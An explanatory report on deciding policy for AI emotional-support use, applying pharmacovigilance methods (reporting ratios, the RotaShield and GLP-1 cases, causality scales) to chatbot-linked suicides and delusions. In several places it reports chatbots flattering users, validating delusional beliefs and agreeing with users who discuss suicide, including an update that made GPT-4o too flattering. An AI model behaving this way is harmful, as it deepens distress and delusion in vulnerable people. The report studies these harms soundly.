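# Deciding whether to allow AI emotional support when benefits are widespread and deaths are rare

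## The decision and the evidence available for it

Emotional-support use means talking to an AI chatbot for comfort, companionship or help with distress, whether or not its maker built it for that. These chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies on almost any subject. This use spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Since then, several families have sued chatbot companies, alleging that a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide, and researchers have begun to study people whose delusions grew during long conversations with one. Someone has to decide whether to allow this use, for whom and on what terms, when the benefits seem common and modest and the worst harms seem rare and irreversible.

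### Three product settings

People have these conversations in three kinds of product. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions and draft emails, and users also confide in them. Companion apps such as Character.AI offer a friend, partner or fictional character, so the company is selling the relationship itself. Other products are marketed as therapy for anxiety, depression or other complaints, and typically use guided exercises.

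Most research on AI emotional support covers different tools from the ones most users choose. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) reviews the earlier literature and finds that most of it concerns companion platforms or tools built for therapy. *AI can be a bridge to care*, from The Jed Foundation, an American charity for young people's mental health, describes a survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. Of these, 12% had used generative AI for their mental health, and 69% of that group had used tools not meant for that purpose. A good trial of a therapy product therefore provides little evidence about what happens when someone tells ChatGPT that they feel worthless.

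People also don't always choose a setting. Marlynn Wei, a psychiatrist interviewed in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), uses the term "relational drift" for when a person starts using a chatbot for work and ends up talking to it about their private life. Etienne Brisson, who founded a Canadian group that collects accounts of chatbot-linked delusions, told Mills Rodrigo that only about 5% of the conversations the group has collected began with someone looking for therapy. People choose to send their stories to the group, so the percentage may not hold more widely. But if it is roughly right, a rule that covers only products labeled as therapy would miss most cases of chatbot-linked delusions.

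### How many people use chatbots this way

The best estimates for American adults come from a Pew Research Center survey, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which questioned 5,119 adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, one in ten used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for support. Among all adults, 44% used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.AI, so the decision again mainly concerns general-purpose products.

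Other polls give much higher numbers, largely because they cover more kinds of use. Newsday reported a poll by Elon University and The Washington Post in which 27% of Americans took "personal, emotional or social queries" to chatbots, a category that included entertainment. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute found that one in three adults used chatbots for emotional support or social interaction, and one in 25 did so daily, according to AI Productivity's *One in Three UK Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Emotional Support*. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports the highest figure, from a survey of 507 adults for George Mason University in which 53.6% said they used chatbots to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. The fivefold spread matters because any estimate of total deaths or total benefit multiplies a risk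 or a gain by the number of users. Even Pew's 10%, the lowest figure, means more than 25 million American adults.

A growing share of young people use chatbots for support. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, or about 8.2 million people nationally, and that 63% of these had told nobody. A year earlier, 13.1% had asked for such advice, according to RAND's announcement of the study, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). In the 2025 survey, 19.8% had received counselling from a professional, almost the same proportion as had asked a chatbot.

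Question wording affects the youth figures about as much as the adult ones. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of American teenagers have got emotional support from chatbots. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) is a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's online safety. It found that 37% of the children who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or about a third of all children in the sample. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, from the same group, reports that 72% of teenagers had tried a companion app at least once. Only about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, so people who quote the 72% as a measure of emotional reliance are misreading it.

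### Who decides, and what they can do

The companies that build the models (the "labs") have the most direct control. Within days, a lab can retrain a model, change how it answers users who mention suicide, block children or end very long sessions. It also holds the conversation logs that everyone else would need to study the problem. But, as Mills Rodrigo points out, a company that earns more when users stay longer has a reason to ignore the problem.

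Medical-device regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, can demand evidence before a product goes on sale and act against it afterwards, but their authority depends on what the maker says the product is for. A panel of clinicians and researchers noted in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* that federal rules do not cover chatbots whose makers don't offer them to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are not covered. The products whose makers promise the least therefore get the least scrutiny, even if they have by far the most distressed users.

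Legislators can close that gap because a statute can cover any setting. They can require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, set special terms for minors or ban a class of product, though the therapy-bot bans that three American states have passed do not cover general-purpose chatbots. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, can use existing consumer-protection statutes to demand internal documents, sue for penalties and negotiate settlements that change how one company behaves.

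Courts act after someone has been hurt. A judge or jury can award damages, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that no researcher has seen. But a court rules on the injury in the case before it, and the users who found comfort in the same product are not parties to that case.

These bodies usually have to decide which users may get emotional support from AI, from which products and with which safeguards, rather than simply whether to allow it. A lab that runs a general-purpose chatbot cannot simply choose "no", because when a student halfway through an essay writes that life is pointless, the model will produce some reply, even if it is a refusal. A regulator might keep a therapy product off the market until its maker has run a trial, a legislature might bar children from companion apps, and a lab might let adults talk freely about grief but refer anyone who shows signs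 of suicidal intent to a crisis line.

The Academy's panel went further and judged each task separately. In its summary, it endorses ChatGPT and Gemini for pointing people to mental health resources, rejects chatbots for crisis intervention and diagnosis, and advises caution about emotional support and simulated relationships. These are expert judgements, and nobody has yet measured most of what they rest on. Judging tasks separately is still sensible, because one chatbot may be good at finding a clinic and bad at talking to someone in acute danger, and a single verdict on the product would hide that.

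### Why the evidence is lopsided

Nearly everything known about benefit comes from asking users. In McBain and colleagues' survey, 92% of the young people who had sought advice from a chatbot called it somewhat or very helpful. RAND warns that these ratings may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter people rather than the quality of the advice. In a Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 16% of all adult chatbot users said chatbots made them happier, 9% said less happy, and 74% saw no effect either way. Most of those people were not seeking support, so the two results can both be true. Neither survey followed anyone to see whether they slept better, called a friend or went back to school.

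The severe harms are suicide, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) and violence. The evidence on them is detailed but comes from relatively few people. Mills Rodrigo describes two papers that analyse nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people with delusional experiences. Brisson's group has gathered almost 450 stories. Lawsuits put private conversations into public filings, but these are one side's allegations until a court tests them. Journalists then choose which cases to cover. ICT Health's *One in five teens use AI for mental health support* summarises an analysis of 36 mental health crises that the world's media had linked to chatbots. The researchers found that coverage leans towards suicides and hospital admissions and may overstate the risk.

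A decision maker can read one person's last conversations with an AI without knowing how often such conversations occur. AI companies could disclose more than anyone else, but they have published little beyond occasional figures, such as OpenAI's estimate of how many users discuss suicide in a given week.

The available evidence includes little about mild harms, such as a teenager gradually ceasing to see friends, or about major benefits. The psychiatrist John Torous told the Academy's panel that researchers have no agreed list of AI-related harms and no standard way to measure them, and that many concentrate on suicide. When someone decides against suicide after talking to a chatbot, they file no complaint and no coroner opens a case. The shortage of evidence about either outcome does not show that it is rare.

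Surveys that compare users with non-users have trouble separating a chatbot's effects from differences in who seeks help. JED surveyed 5,500 schoolchildren, and those who turned to AI when distressed reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Kayla Anderson, who leads JED's research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether the chatbots do damage or whether troubled students go to them. McBain and colleagues similarly found that young people who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of using a chatbot for it. Epidemiologists call this problem confounding by indication, where a product looks harmful because the people who use it were already in trouble.

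Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that 39% of American adults think chatbots do more to hurt lonely people who use them, while 19% think they do more to help. Among adults under 30, who use chatbots the most, 49% said they do more to hurt. Legislators will notice these results, but the respondents had no better access to the effects than anyone else, and 27% said they were not sure.

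### The basic concepts in one invented example

In an example with invented numbers, 100,000 people use a chatbot for emotional support for one year. During that year, 22 of them die by suicide, and three of the families write to the company or a regulator to say that their relative had been confiding in the chatbot.

The three letters are a signal, meaning information that suggests a possible new harm and deserves investigation but does not prove cause. To learn more, an investigator needs the base rate, which is how often the event occurs in a comparable population regardless of the product. Suppose 20 of every 100,000 comparable people die by suicide in a year, and 22 of every 100,000 users do. If the investigator used the general-population rate of 14 instead of 20, the chatbot would appear responsible for eight of those 22 deaths, but six of the eight would reflect only that unhappy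 people are more likely to seek comfort from it.

Relative risk is the risk among users divided by the risk the same people would have had without the product. In the example it is 22 / 20, or 1.1. The excess follows directly:

excess deaths = users × base rate × (relative risk − 1) = 100,000 × 0.0002 × 0.1 = 2

A difference of two deaths per 100,000 users would be serious in a product with tens of millions of users, but a simple count of deaths in a group of 100,000 would not reveal it. When 20 deaths are expected in a year, chance alone puts the total below 16 or above 24 in about one year out of three.

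Attributable deaths are those that, without the product, would not have happened when they did, and there may be more than two of them. Perhaps the chatbot led to five deaths and averted three others. The total would still be 22 and the relative risk still 1.1, because that ratio captures only the net effect. This matters for policy because removing the chatbot would prevent the five deaths but allow the other three, whereas a safeguard that worked only in the dangerous conversations could prevent the five while the chatbot still averted the three. Even a relative risk of exactly 1 is compatible with a product that causes some deaths and averts as many others.

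The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people if the product had been absent or different. Suppose 20 of them would die with no chatbot. The existing chatbot averts three of those deaths, but five others are attributable to it, so 22 people die, two more than with no chatbot. Suppose a safer version prevents four of the five attributable deaths but, because it is more guarded, averts only two of the original 20. Then 19 people die, three fewer than with the existing chatbot. A legislature considering a ban needs to compare the existing chatbot with no chatbot, while a lab deciding whether to ship the safer version needs to compare the two versions. Quite a few public arguments about chatbots and suicide go wrong because one side compares the product to nothing and the other compares it to a good therapist.

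### The order of the steps

Drug regulators have long worked on a similar problem, since a trial of a few thousand patients will usually miss a harm that affects one in 50,000. They use pharmacovigilance, the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines already in use. It suggests starting with reports, because a harm has to be described before anyone can count it. The next step is to assess what caused particular deaths, and the one after that is to estimate how many such users would be expected to die anyway. Without that estimate, even a long list of deaths doesn't show how large the harm is.

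Investigators need to assess benefits with the same care. They first need to establish what users gain, by users' own account and in controlled trials, and then what those users would have done without the chatbot, since comfort counts for less if a friend would have given it. Only then can anyone weigh deaths against small gains and choose between a ban, limits and open use. Lawsuits over individual deaths often force that choice before the earlier steps are complete. Monitoring has to follow whatever the choice is, and it matters more for chatbots than for pills. A pill approved ten years ago still has the same chemistry, but a lab may replace the model behind a chatbot several times in a year, and the risk that investigators measured in the old model may not carry over to the new one.

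## Collecting reports of harm and reading them as signals

Drug regulators often first hear of a new harm through spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited accounts of harm that followed the use of a product. In the United States, reports about vaccines go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), jointly run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to CDC's July 1999 bulletin *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, manufacturers must report every adverse event they hear of. Doctors, patients and families may also submit reports. Nobody has to show that the vaccine caused the harm, so VAERS collects many coincidences along with the first cases of harms too rare for a trial to find.

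### How a report becomes a signal

Once a report arrives, someone has to code it. A mother may write that her son "talked about not being here any more", while a psychiatrist writes "suicidal ideation". A coder has to file both under one term before they can be counted together. According to EUPATI, a European training programme for patients, the European database of suspected drug reactions uses a shared medical dictionary called MedDRA for this.

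Analysts then check whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than for the rest. If it does, people read the narratives, phone the doctor or the family, and check the diagnosis and the timing. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by specialists in Italy and Sweden, describes the statistical comparison as a first screen that cannot replace this clinical reading.

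The most common comparison uses a two-by-two table. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about one product, 20 of which mention suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and 100,000 reports about all other products, 500 of which mention them.

| | Suicidality | Any other event | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This product | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other products | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

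If suicidality had no connection with this product in particular, it should make up about the same share of reports in both rows. For the other products that share is 500 / 100,000, or 0.5%, so 1,000 reports should include about five that mention suicidality. In fact they include 20. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) expresses the difference:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (20 / 1,000) ÷ (500 / 100,000) = 0.02 ÷ 0.005 = 4

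A common rule flags a product and an event for attention when there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-square statistic is at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and here it is about 41. Some analysts prefer the reporting odds ratio, ad / bc, which is 4.06 for the same table.

### What a ratio of 4 does not show

The table counts only reports, so a PRR of 4 does not show that users of the product are four times as likely to become suicidal. The PRR would be 4 whether the twenty reports came from 10,000 users (one in 500) or 10 million (one in 500,000). Pharmacovigilance specialists call the unknown number of users the missing denominator.

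The ratio also depends on complaints that have nothing to do with suicide. If 500 of the people who reported headaches or nausea had not filed reports, the product would have 20 suicidality reports among 500, and the PRR would be 8 even though no more users were suicidal. Thousands of complaints about nausea can also lower the ratio enough to hide a real problem.

Publicity can distort the PRR just as much. If a newspaper story about the product and suicide prompts 20 more users who had suicidal thoughts to report them, the product will have 40 such reports out of 1,020, and its PRR will rise to 7.8. Duplicates also inflate the PRR, because a doctor, a relative and a manufacturer may all report the same event. If 10 of the original 20 reports were duplicates, the PRR without them would be about 2.

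Under-reporting does not change the ratio if people report the same fraction of every kind of event, say half, for every product. But people report events they suspect a product caused. A doctor who sees suicidal thoughts in a depressed patient will probably blame the depression, and may never think to mention the new drug or the chatbot.

For these reasons, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* rules out using such ratios alone to estimate risk or to rank products by safety. Researchers who compared the ratios with relative risks from proper studies found only moderate to weak correlations. The ratios do work as a screen, though. PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring* reports that when the European Medicines Agency (EMA) tested statistical screening on its own database, the screening could have detected safety issues earlier than routine methods in about 54%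 of cases with a clinically important report.

### RotaShield, where the reports were right

On 31 August 1998, American regulators licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment folds into another, as had one of 4,633 in the comparison group. The difference was not statistically significant, so the manufacturer listed the condition on the package insert and officials asked doctors to report it.

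Between December 1998 and early June 1999, VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield, and the total reached 15 by early July. In the previous eight years, it had received four such reports after other vaccines. Investigators telephoned doctors and parents, and X-ray imaging had confirmed all 15 cases. Twelve of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

CDC then worked out how many cases to expect by chance. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. One week of observation after each dose adds up to roughly 29,000 infant-years, and New York hospital records from before the vaccine showed 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years:

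expected cases = 1,500,000 × (1 / 52) × (51 / 100,000) ≈ 15

VAERS held only 11 reports that fitted the calculation, fewer than would be expected by chance. CDC did not clear the vaccine on that basis, because it knew that doctors fail to report many cases and because two other sources suggested a higher risk. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times that in unvaccinated infants after adjusting for age, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.7 to 50. The rate in Minnesota was similar. On 16 July 1999, CDC recommended postponing the vaccine until at least November. Rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm.

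The larger studies confirmed the suspicion. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* describes a comparison of 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not. It showed that vaccination raised the risk 37-fold three to seven days after the first dose. A study of 463,277 children in managed care found a 30-fold increase. This amounted to one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999.

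By the end of that year, VAERS had received 112 reports of cases that began before mid-August, and medical records or the infants' doctors confirmed 98 of them. The publicity did stimulate reporting, and most of the new reports described real cases of intussusception that nobody had reported before. The vaccine did not necessarily cause every case. Even after this surge, CDC estimated under-reporting at about 50%.

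The decision also depended on where it was made. Rotavirus killed 20 to 40 American children a year, and CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* attributes the withdrawal partly to the perception that oral rehydration could prevent most severe complications in the United States. Worldwide, the virus killed an estimated 600,000 children a year, and the vaccine's excess risk might have been worth taking in a country where rotavirus killed many children.

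RotaShield was close to an ideal case for spontaneous reporting. Doctors could see the obstruction on an X-ray, the manufacturer knew how many doses it had shipped, and the danger came within days of an oral dose whose date was recorded. Intussusception was more common among infants than suicide is among adults, but it still stood out because investigators could look at one short window after the dose. Someone who opens a chatbot every day is always within a day of their last use, so investigators have no such window.

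### GLP-1 drugs, where the reports led to reassurance

Doctors prescribe GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide (sold for weight loss as Wegovy) for type 2 diabetes and obesity. In July 2023 the EMA opened a review after the Icelandic medicines agency passed on reports of suicidal thoughts and thoughts of self-injury in users, according to The Pharmacist. The FDA began its own investigation the same month. That year, Reuters counted 265 reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the FDA's database since 2010 among people taking these or similar medicines, according to KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*.

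Georgios Schoretsanitis and colleagues then applied ratio methods to the worldwide reports. They found 107 reports of suicidal or self-injurious reactions for semaglutide and 162 for liraglutide, an older drug of the same class, according to HealthDay's *Semaglutide-Linked Suicidal Ideation ID'd in Disproportionality Analysis* (2024). The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Suicidal ideation more commonly reported as reaction to semaglutide* says that reporting of suicidal ideation was 45% higher for semaglutide than for all other drugs, and 4.45 times as high among people who also took antidepressants. The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because people on antidepressants are more likely to have suicidal thoughts whatever else they take.

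Four months before that analysis appeared, the EMA's safety committee concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link (EMA, *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024*, 2024). The FDA took longer. Its preliminary review of January 2024 found no association in the trials, but each trial had too few cases to rule out a small risk.

So the FDA pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or in depression, anxiety or psychosis. It also used insurance claims to compare 1.16 million people with diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million who started a different kind of diabetes drug, and found no increase in intentional self-harm. On 13 January 2026, the agency asked the makers of Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound to remove the suicidality warning from their labels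 (FDA, 2026). The labels had carried the warning since the drugs were approved, based on experience with older weight-loss medicines. The warning may have led to some of the reports, since a doctor who reads it is more likely to ask about suicidal thoughts.

The FDA's claims study covered only people with type 2 diabetes, so it is weaker evidence about people who take the drug only to lose weight. Still, the claims study and the placebo trials together are far stronger evidence than any ratio of reports. Assembling that evidence took two and a half years. It was possible only because companies had run the trials and insurers had recorded who started which drug and when, and chatbot investigators have no comparable data.

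### The reports that exist for chatbots

The nearest thing to a drug-reporting system is a web form run by the Human Line Project, a Canadian support group founded by Etienne Brisson, where people can describe harm they link to a chatbot. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses it received between August 2025 and February 2026 in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. Brisson is a co-author, but researchers at King's College London, where most of the team work, coded the responses. The team kept 185 of the 237 responses after removing those that were empty, lacked detail or were duplicates. Of these, 95 came from people describing themselves and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

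Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each account. They judged that 102 of the 185 described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the belief in 50 of those. Eleven reports mentioned suicidal thoughts. Four second-hand reports described a death by suicide. Nobody checked the accounts against medical records, and the researchers present their work as early signal detection that cannot show how common the harm is or what caused it.

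Even clinicians found the reports hard to code. Before a third rater settled disagreements, the pairs agreed in 71% of cases on whether delusions were present. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.52 (1 is perfect). Brief accounts written months later often omit how firmly someone held a belief. Social isolation appeared 54 percentage points more often in second-hand accounts than in first-hand ones, perhaps because people with delusions don't notice their own isolation, or because relatives write in only about the worst cases.

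The questions on the form probably explain part of the difference. There was a direct question for relatives about whether the person had withdrawn from others, but none about earlier psychiatric diagnoses. Such a diagnosis appears in 55% of first-hand reports and 9% of second-hand ones, but this doesn't show that the people whose relatives wrote in had been healthier.

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026), the study that ICT Health summarised, examines news coverage of 36 crises. Two coders reviewed 71 articles in English and French, nearly all published in the four months after mid-September 2025. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles with enough detail to classify. That 57% is a share of articles, so a death that ten outlets covered would count ten times.

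Chat logs or screenshots were the main source for 34 of 61 articles, and police or medical documents were the main source for only one. Only four of the 71 articles mentioned any alternative explanation. Of the 45 articles for which the coders recorded anything about legal action, 42 referred to a lawsuit, so a death that leads to litigation is far more likely to enter this record than one that does not. Hudon does not claim that the cases are typical. In *AI chatbots and mental health*, an Open Forum piece for a general audience, the psychiatrist compares the present stage to the period when scattered reports of birth defects from thalidomide had appeared but no epidemiological study had been done.

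Clinical records avoid some of these problems because clinicians write them for other reasons. A Danish team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings such as "ChatGBT", and published the results in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients, 11 of whom had worsening delusions. Aarhus University's *New research* also lists suicidal ideation and eating disorders among the most common problems, and notes that some other patients used chatbots constructively, to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness.

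The 38 cases don't give a reliable estimate of the risk to chatbot users. Dividing them by the 54,000 patients gives 0.07%, but nobody knows how many of those patients used a chatbot. Dividing by the 126 gives 30%, but clinicians have more reason to note chatbot use that worries them than use that seems harmless. Østergaard calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg, and thinks part of the rise over time reflects clinicians' growing awareness. The team says the study does not establish causation. South London's psychiatric service has approved a project to measure how often patients' records mention chatbots and which groups use them, according to South London and Maudsley, but the results will also depend on what clinicians write down.

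Searching medical records by keyword alone can mislead. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* covers patients with psychosis at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States between December 2022 and April 2026. Raters judged that 28 of the 73 patients whose notes mentioned AI had "AI psychosis", in most cases because a chatbot had reinforced an existing problem. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and a keyword count would have grouped them with the first 28.

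Automated news monitoring can overstate the evidence of harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents. Its machine-written entry on the Danish study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, classifies the research as an incident in which chatbots directly led to harm. The Danish researchers made a weaker claim, but anyone who later counts incidents in the database will include their study.

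### Why the ratio does not carry over

A proportional reporting ratio (PRR) requires reports on many products and many kinds of event, all received and coded in the same way by one system. The Human Line Project's form collects only harms that people blame on AI, and ChatGPT accounts for 68% of its reports. The data therefore provide no "all other products" group for comparison, and few everyday complaints to compare with the serious ones.

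In Hudon's set, suicide was the outcome in eight of the ten articles about Character.AI and 27 of the 51 about ChatGPT. The first proportion is about 1.5 times the second, but this ratio means almost nothing because several articles may describe one death, all ten Character.AI articles concerned minors, and journalists chose which stories to run. Restricting the comparison to chatbots removes none of these problems.

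A shared database would help if it collected all kinds of complaints about every major chatbot, and perhaps about social media and meditation apps too. Even then, ratios would work poorly for suicidality, because spontaneous reporting works best for rare events that a product plainly causes. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* recommends using health records for events that are common even without the product. Its example is the painkiller rofecoxib, for which linked claims and medical records could have revealed the excess of heart attacks about four years before spontaneous reports did.

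Labs have better usage data than drug regulators. A lab knows how many people used each model and for how long, so it can calculate reports per million users or per million hours and compare versions. These figures would not reveal the true rate of harm, because most harmed users never report it and publicity would still push the figures up. But a sudden rise in reports just after an update, with no news story to explain it, would be worth investigating within days.

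### What a useful report would contain

The harms reported in the King's data cluster between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that in April OpenAI admitted that an update had made its GPT-4o model too flattering, and that ChatGPT gained memory across conversations the same month. Either change could have contributed, or the cluster could simply reflect rising use. The form asked relatives which product the person had used, but not which version or whether memory was on, so researchers cannot separate these explanations from these reports alone. Only 86 of the 185 reports gave a date of onset, and only 64 gave enough information to work out how long the person had used the chatbot.

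*Digital Adverse Events* proposes a common vocabulary. It defines a digital adverse event as unintended mental, behavioural or social harm that follows contact with a digital system, without assuming that the system caused it. Each report would be classified by type of problem, presumed mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and features of the system. This is a sensible start on coding, but asking for a "presumed mechanism" invites reporters to guess at a cause, and it would be better for an investigator to fill that in later.

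What is already known about these cases suggests other fields to include. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on a single patient, advises clinicians to ask which models a patient uses, why, how often, and with what effect on work and relationships. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Hamilton Morrin, who led the King's study, and other colleagues argue that users tend to drift into delusion or crisis over days or weeks. If so, a screenshot of the worst message will leave out most of what an investigator needs. The following list combines these suggestions with fields that would fill gaps in the existing data.

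| Field | What it lets an investigator do |
|---|---|
| Product, model version and dates of use | Compare the onset of harm with updates |
| Memory, custom instructions, chosen character | Reconstruct what shaped the replies |
| Purpose, length of use, hours per day | See whether use grew before the harm or after it |
| Full transcript with times | Read the whole course of the conversation, including helpful replies |
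| Warnings or crisis lines shown | Check whether safeguards worked and what the user did next |
| Outcome, its date and who established it | Separate a diagnosis from a relative's impression |
| Psychiatric history, medicines, drug use, sleep, recent losses | Consider other explanations |
| Who is reporting, and what prompted them | Allow for second-hand accounts, publicity and lawsuits |
| A case number shared between databases | Remove duplicates |

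Few families could complete this form. A parent may not have the password, and hardly any users know which version of a model they were using. The company knows the version, so a workable system would let the family start a report and require the company to add the technical fields, as far as a regulator can legally compel it. Access to transcripts would need limits because they hold some of the most private things a person has written. Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem. The FDA publishes the coded parts of its reports but withholds the narratives, which researchers must request.

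The form could also ask about good outcomes. The international definition of a signal that drug-safety specialists adopted in 2009 covers beneficial effects as well as adverse ones, so reports of averted suicides would belong in the same database. These reports would be as unverified and self-selected as the reports of harm, and they would also need a transcript, a history and a follow-up call.

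## Judging whether a chatbot caused a particular death

Once reports suggest that a product may have caused harm, someone has to judge whether it caused a particular person's injury or death. Drug-safety specialists call this causality assessment, and they do not agree on how to do it. A 2008 review found 34 methods, according to *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*. Two of the most widely used are the WHO-UMC categories and the Naranjo scale. With either one, assessors consider whether the timing fits, whether something else could explain the event, and what happened when the patient stopped the drug and when they restarted it.

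### The WHO-UMC categories

The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden give assessors six categories. An expert reads the whole case and picks one. The table condenses the criteria set out in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024).

| Category | What the assessor must find |
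|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; disease and other drugs cannot explain the event; a plausible response to stopping; a specific, recognised type of event; a return on restarting, if that test is necessary |
| Probable or likely | Reasonable timing; disease and other drugs are unlikely explanations; a reasonable response to stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing; disease or other drugs could also explain the event; information on stopping may be missing |
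| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable; disease or other drugs offer a plausible explanation |
| Conditional or unclassified | The assessor needs more data or is still examining it |
| Unassessable or unclassifiable | Information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

On a strict reading, a suicide cannot be graded higher than "possible", because the top two categories require seeing how a person responds after they stop using the chatbot, and nobody can observe that in someone who has died. The same grade can apply to a person who spent weeks discussing suicide with a chatbot that agreed with them and to a person who only asked it for recipes. So "possible" in a case file does not necessarily mean that the evidence was weak.

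### The Naranjo scale

Researchers at the University of Toronto published the Naranjo scale in 1981 to make these judgements more uniform. The assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points. The questions and scores below come from LiverTox, an American government reference on liver injury caused by drugs. The last column applies them to a suicide after chatbot use.

| Question | Yes / No | For a suicide |
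|---|---|---|
| 1. Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 / 0 | Disputed |
| 2. Did the event come after the drug? | +2 / −1 | Yes for the death, often no for the suicidal thoughts |
| 3. Did it improve on stopping? | +1 / 0 | Unanswerable |
| 4. Did it return on restarting? | +2 / −1 | Unanswerable |
| 5. Could other causes alone have produced it? | −1 / +2 | Nearly always disputed |
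| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 / +1 | Unanswerable |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 / 0 | No equivalent |
| 8. Did it vary with the dose? | +1 / 0 | Logs show hours of use, but distress can also increase use |
| 9. Did the patient react similarly to an earlier exposure? | +1 / 0 | Sometimes, if an earlier crisis came during use |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 / 0 | Yes, but only that the person died by suicide |

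An answer of "do not know" scores zero. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and zero or less "doubtful". The maximum is 13, but a suicide can score at most 8 because it can't earn the five points from questions 3, 4, 6 and 7. LiverTox allows a "yes" to question 4 without a restart if the causal link is already well known, but for chatbots that link is in dispute.

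At the low end, the scale can also rate a chatbot as a "possible" cause of a death it had nothing to do with. Suppose a man with severe depression used a chatbot only for recipes and later died by suicide. The case scores 2 because the death came after he began using the chatbot, loses 1 because depression could explain the death, and gains 1 because a coroner confirmed the suicide. The total is 2, which is enough for a rating of "possible".

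Question 5, on alternative causes, can move the total by three points. Under LiverTox's instructions, a risk factor does not count as an alternative cause, and assessors may answer "no" only after a systematic search has excluded other causes. A liver specialist can rule out viral hepatitis with a test, but no test can show that a person's depression would not have led to suicide on its own. One assessor may therefore call the depression a risk factor and another an alternative cause, and the honest answer will often be "do not know".

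Investigators can learn more from cases in which the person survived. If someone's suicidal thoughts eased during a month away from a chatbot and came back when the person started using it again, investigators could answer questions 3 and 4. But people often stop using the chatbot when they enter hospital and start medication, and LiverTox gives no point for an improvement that follows treatment of the underlying illness.

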